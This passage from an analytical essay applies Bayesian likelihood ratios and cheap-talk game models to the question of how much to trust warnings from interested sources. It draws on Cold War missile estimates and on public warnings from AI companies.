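| Source | Warns if danger is real | Warns if it is not | Likelihood ratio | Chance of danger after a warning | Chance of danger after silence |
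|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinterested expert | 0.9 | 0.05 | 18 | 67% | 1% |
| Gains from alarm | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 14% | 3% |
| Loses from alarm | 0.4 | 0.05 | 8 | 47% | 7% |

The source's interest in alarm makes its warning much weaker evidence, but the warning still raises the listener's estimate above 10%. It could lower the estimate only if the source warned less often when the danger was real than when it wasn't. Critics who treat an AI company's warnings as a sign that AI is safe are therefore mistaken, unless they can explain why the company would warn less about a real danger.

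The source that loses from alarm is more believable when it warns, but it misses 60 of the 100 real dangers. A government that listened only to such sources would hear few false alarms but would often get no warning of a real danger.

The size of the discount depends mainly on how often an interested source raises false alarms, and a rate of 0.6 may be too high. In the experiment by Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, auditors were about 1.4 times as likely to approve a firm's accounts if they imagined working for the firm instead of for an investor. If an interest in alarm had the same effect on the disinterested expert's false alarms, their rate would rise from 0.05 to 0.07, and a warning would still raise the listener's estimate of the probability of danger to 59%. But real sponsors pay their sources and pick them for their views, which nobody had done with those auditors, so the right discount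 is probably larger than the experiment suggests.

### Ten warnings from one sponsor

If ten sources are each weak evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, and make their mistakes independently, the listener can multiply the ratios. The result is 1.5<sup>10</sup>, or about 58, which raises the chance of danger from 10% to 86%.

The multiplication fails if all ten work from the same sponsor's figures. Then either all of them warn or none do, so ten warnings are exactly as likely as one. The ratio is still 1.5, and the listener's estimate should rise only to 14%. RAND's missile studies in the late 1950s could not confirm the Air Force's estimates for this reason, because they drew on those estimates themselves.

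Ten warnings can be even less informative than one if a sponsor selected the people who gave them. A sponsor with many people to choose from can find ten who would give a warning whether or not the danger was real. The likelihood ratio is then 1, and the listener learns nothing from the warnings. The same applies when an AI company hires ten experts who offer reassurance.

### An expert who chooses the words

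So far each source has either warned or kept quiet. Real experts can also choose how strongly to warn, and they know that listeners will discount what they say. Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) shows how much a listener can learn from such an expert.

In their model the expert knows the truth and the listener does not. The expert can send any message without penalty, and the listener cannot check it before deciding what to do. In the simplest version the truth, *t*, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Here *t* can stand for the size of a threat, and the listener's action, *a*, for the size of the response. The listener loses (*a* − *t*)<sup>2</sup>, so the best response is to match the threat. The expert loses (*a* − *t* − *b*)<sup>2</sup>, where *b* is the expert's bias, and so always wants a response larger than the threat by *b*.

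If the bias is 0.1 and the listener believes every number, an expert who sees a threat of 0.5 will report 0.6. A listener who knows this will subtract 0.1, so the expert will report 0.7, and the listener will have to subtract more, which soon makes exact numbers meaningless.

A vaguer kind of message can survive. Let the expert call the threat "low" if it is below some cut-off *c* and "high" if it is above. The listener responds to each word with the middle of its range, which is *c*/2 for "low" and (1 + *c*)/2 for "high". The expert has no reason to lie if, when the threat is exactly *c*, both responses are equally good. That requires the expert's preferred response, *c* + *b*, to be halfway between them:

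*c* + *b* = ½ × [*c*/2 + (1 + *c*)/2], so *c* = ½ − 2*b*

With a bias of 0.1, the cut-off is 0.3, and the listener responds to "low" with 0.15 and to "high" with 0.65. An expert who sees a threat of 0.3 would like a response of 0.4, which is 0.25 from each. The expert prefers to call any larger threat "high" and any smaller one "low", so the listener can believe either word.

A less biased expert can use more messages. Tang and Ogaku (2025), in *Linguistic Indirectness in Public Cheap-Talk Games*, restate the general rule that the expert can use at most *N* messages when the bias is at least 1/[2*N*(*N* + 1)] but below 1/[2*N*(*N* − 1)]. The expert can therefore use a third message only if the bias is below 1/12. At a bias of 0.25, the cut-off reaches zero and the expert conveys nothing. The last column of the table shows how much the best set of messages reduces the listener's average squared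 error, compared with hearing nothing and always choosing 0.5.

| Bias | Most messages | What each message means | Reduction in the listener's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 0–0.13, 0.13–0.47, 0.47–1 | 81% |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0–0.3, 0.3–1 | 63% |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0–0.1, 0.1–1 | 27% |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 0–1 | None |

An expert who leans towards alarm thus gives precise reassurance but vague warnings. With a bias of 0.1, "low" means a threat between 0 and 0.3, while "high" means anything from 0.3 to 1. An expert who sees a threat of 0.95 cannot persuade the listener to respond with more than 0.65, because an expert who saw 0.5 would have used the same word. The bias then hurts the expert as well as the listener, because the listener cannot tell a truthful warning of extreme danger from an ordinary exaggeration.

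Complete cynicism is also stable in this model, however small the bias. If the listener ignores the expert, the expert has no reason to choose words carefully, and the listener is then right to ignore them. So a public that treats all company warnings as marketing could lose information.

A survey of experiments by Blume, Lai and Lim (2017) found that senders are more honest than the model predicts, persistently conveying more information than it allows. In an experiment by Chung and Harbaugh, most people were somewhat reluctant to lie, and listeners only partly discounted biased advice. Making the advisers' incentives public could improve communication, but did not guarantee unbiased advice.

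An AI company also rarely speaks to one listener at a time. In the simplest case that Tang and Ogaku study, a speaker who also cares about a witness's opinion becomes effectively more biased and may speak more vaguely. But a second audience can keep a speaker honest. Blume and colleagues describe a model by Joseph Farrell and Robert Gibbons in which an expert would mislead each of two listeners in private but tells the truth when addressing them together, because a lie that helps the expert with one listener does harm with the other. If investors want to hear that a model is powerful and regulators want to hear that it is safe, a statement that both will read deserves more trust than a private briefing to either.

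### Advice that goes against the adviser

In the first table, a warning from a source that gains from alarm raises the listener's estimate of the chance of danger only from 10% to 14%, while silence lowers it to 3%. The listener learns more from silence because the source was expected to warn.

In 1985, the political scientist Randall Calvert published a model of how a rational decision maker uses imperfect advice. Myers (1998) applies it to foreign policy in *When biased advice is a good thing*, arguing that an unexpected recommendation from a biased adviser can alert a leader to a policy's dangers in a way that neutral advice cannot.

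Suppose an official will fund a safety programme only if the chance of danger is above 40%, and starts at 10%. A neutral but fallible adviser warns with probability 0.8 if the danger is real and 0.2 if it is not. The ratio is 4, so a warning raises the official's estimate to 31%, which is too low to fund the programme. A warning from the source that loses from alarm raises it to 47%, which is enough, even though the neutral adviser misses fewer real dangers. The disinterested expert in the table would be better still, but is much harder to find.

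It can therefore be rational to consult people who share your leanings, which Calvert calls selective exposure. Such advisers are worth consulting because of the rare occasions when they object, but a leader who surrounds himself with them may enjoy their agreement and ignore their objections.

### When rivals correct each other

*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) studies a different situation, in which interested parties can hide evidence but cannot fake it. A sufficiently sceptical listener can then get the truth from just one of them.

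Suppose a company has run a safety test with scores from 1 to 5, where 5 is safest, and can publish its score or keep it secret. A company that scores 5 will publish. Outsiders will then assume that a silent company scored 4 or less, so a company with a 4 will want to publish too, and so on down the scale. This argument works only if outsiders know that the company ran the test and which result it wanted. When xAI released Grok 4 without a safety report, outsiders could not be sure there were any results to hide.

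Competition between sources can help a less sophisticated listener. If their interests are sufficiently opposed, at least one of them has a reason to correct any mistake the listener is about to make. This works only if that source has the evidence. In August 1960 the armed services had opposed interests in the missile estimates, but none of them could prove how many launchers the Soviets would have.

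Averaging the forecasts would not have helped either. The Air Force forecast 700 launchers for mid-1963 and the Army and Navy forecast 200, so the midpoint was 450, about five times the true number of 91. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosophers Scott Aikin and John Casey use the term "bothsiderism" for the mistake of seeing good arguments on both sides and concluding that the truth must be in the middle.

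Rivalry between AI companies is most useful for exposing faults in a particular product. As a competitor, Amazon had reason to report the way around Fable's safeguards, and it could demonstrate the method. A company has much less reason to expose a weakness that its own models share, and no company can prove whether AI will eventually cause human extinction.

A leader can sometimes do better by consulting fewer advisers. *The Choice of Political Advisors* (Migrow, Park and Squintani, 2025) models a leader who can consult an ally, a better-informed but more biased adviser, or both. As the informed adviser's bias grows, the leader may first drop the ally, because this keeps the informed adviser truthful. If the bias grows further, the leader drops the informed adviser and relies on the ally. A government should be careful about using the first result to justify hearing from AI companies without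 independent evaluators, since an evaluator such as METR can also check some of a company's data.

### One dissent and one warning

The Air Force's forecast of 700 launchers is a fairly easy case, because more Soviet missiles clearly helped the argument for more American ones. The Air Force also forecast more missiles than the other agencies did, whether the Soviets were building few launchers or many.

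Suppose, then, that the Air Force would dissent with probability 0.95 if a large Soviet build-up was coming and 0.85 if it was not (these figures are also invented). Its dissent would be about 1.1 times as likely if the build-up was coming, so a senator who had thought a large build-up 30% likely should have moved to 32% after hearing it. The exact figure of 700 deserved no more weight than the word "high", since the Air Force could have chosen a different number just as easily.

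The senator could also have looked at the Air Force's reasons. The Air Force had a strong incentive to produce a photograph of a launch site that the other agencies had missed, and it produced none, so it probably had none. In 1961 it cut its forecast for mid-1963 by more than half. That cut was more informative than its dissents, because the lower figure weakened its case for money.

The AI warning is harder to weigh because people on the two sides of the AI debate disagree about whether such warnings serve Anthropic's interests. In September 2026, Amodei warned that AI might soon be able to direct a swarm of agents that could take over the whole internet. By the figures in the first table, a listener who had thought this 10% likely should move to 14% if they believe such warnings help Anthropic, by attracting investors or by leading to rules that hold back its competitors. A listener who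 believes the warnings hurt Anthropic, by frightening customers and provoking the government, should move from 10% to 47%. This difference comes entirely from the listener's beliefs about Anthropic's interests, since Amodei's words and evidence are the same in both cases.

A listener who thinks Anthropic is equally likely to gain or lose from warnings should put the chance that a warning is correct at 18%. Out of 1,000 possible dangers, a source that gains from alarm gives 630 warnings and a source that loses from it gives 85, and 130 of those 715 warnings are correct. The chance is lower than the average of the two sources' accuracy rates, about 31%, because most warnings come from the source that gains. Hearing a warning should therefore make the listener 88% sure, up from 50%, that the speaker gains from alarm. Even a listener who started out 90% sure that warnings hurt Anthropic should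 put the chance that a warning is correct at only 32%.

This supports the cynical view that companies would warn less often if they did not gain from it. But that support depends on assuming that a source that gains from alarm warns about 60% of imaginary dangers. If the true figure were closer to the one the auditors' experiment suggests, it would matter much less which kind of source Anthropic was.

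Listeners can judge a warning better by dividing it into separate claims, because Anthropic gains more from some than from others. The claim that AI can direct a swarm of agents is also an advertisement for such AI. The admission that Anthropic's weapons filters had a gap for eleven months would attract no customers, so a listener should discount it very little.

### Unknown motives and sincere beliefs

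In Crawford and Sobel's model, the listener knows how biased the expert is, and in which direction. *Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) describes several models that relax assumptions like this. John Morgan and Phillip Stocken studied a listener who is unsure whether the expert is biased at all. They found that an unbiased expert can report a sufficiently low value exactly, but not a high one, because an exaggerator would use the same words. An honest employee of an AI company who thinks the danger is extreme has this problem.

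Concern for reputation can make a source more honest. In Wojciech Olszewski's model, a listener has some information of their own and thinks the expert may be someone who always tells the truth. An expert who cares enough about seeming honest then reveals everything. A company that expects METR to examine its data is in a somewhat similar position, as long as METR can publish what it finds.

Some employees may know about a danger but be afraid to say so. Blume, Lai and Lim discuss a survey method for sensitive subjects, called randomised response, that could protect them. Each employee privately rolls a die, answers "yes" if it lands on six, and otherwise answers truthfully. An employer who sees a "yes" cannot tell whether the employee meant it. If 25% of the staff answered "yes" when asked whether their company was hiding a serious danger, the survey's organisers could work out the true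 share, *s*:

1/6 + (5/6) × *s* = 0.25, so *s* = 10%

The method works only if the employees follow the instructions, and it cannot correct a mistaken belief that they sincerely hold.

Sincere belief is a bigger problem for Crawford and Sobel's model, in which the expert knows the truth and calculates what to reveal. Stoertz thought most of the Air Force officers he knew believed their own estimates. A sincere expert can be easier to learn from than a calculating one. If an officer overestimated every threat by 0.1 and reported exactly what he believed, a listener could recover the truth by subtracting 0.1.

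Motivated reasoning is harder to correct for than a fast clock because the listener seldom knows the size of the error, which may vary with the subject or the stakes. Some evidence may also be lost before anyone reports it. If an analyst never looks for signs that the Soviets have stopped building missiles, correcting the final estimate cannot recover what the search would have found.

The likelihood ratio compares how often a speaker warns when a danger is real with how often they warn when it is not, so it doesn't depend on whether they are calculating or sincere. A record of past warnings is therefore better evidence than a theory about motives. Before voting money for missiles, Congress could have compared the Air Force's bomber forecasts with the number of Soviet bombers that had appeared. Nobody can compile such a record for human extinction, but AI companies also make predictions that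 outsiders can check within months, such as Amodei's forecast of how much code AI would write.
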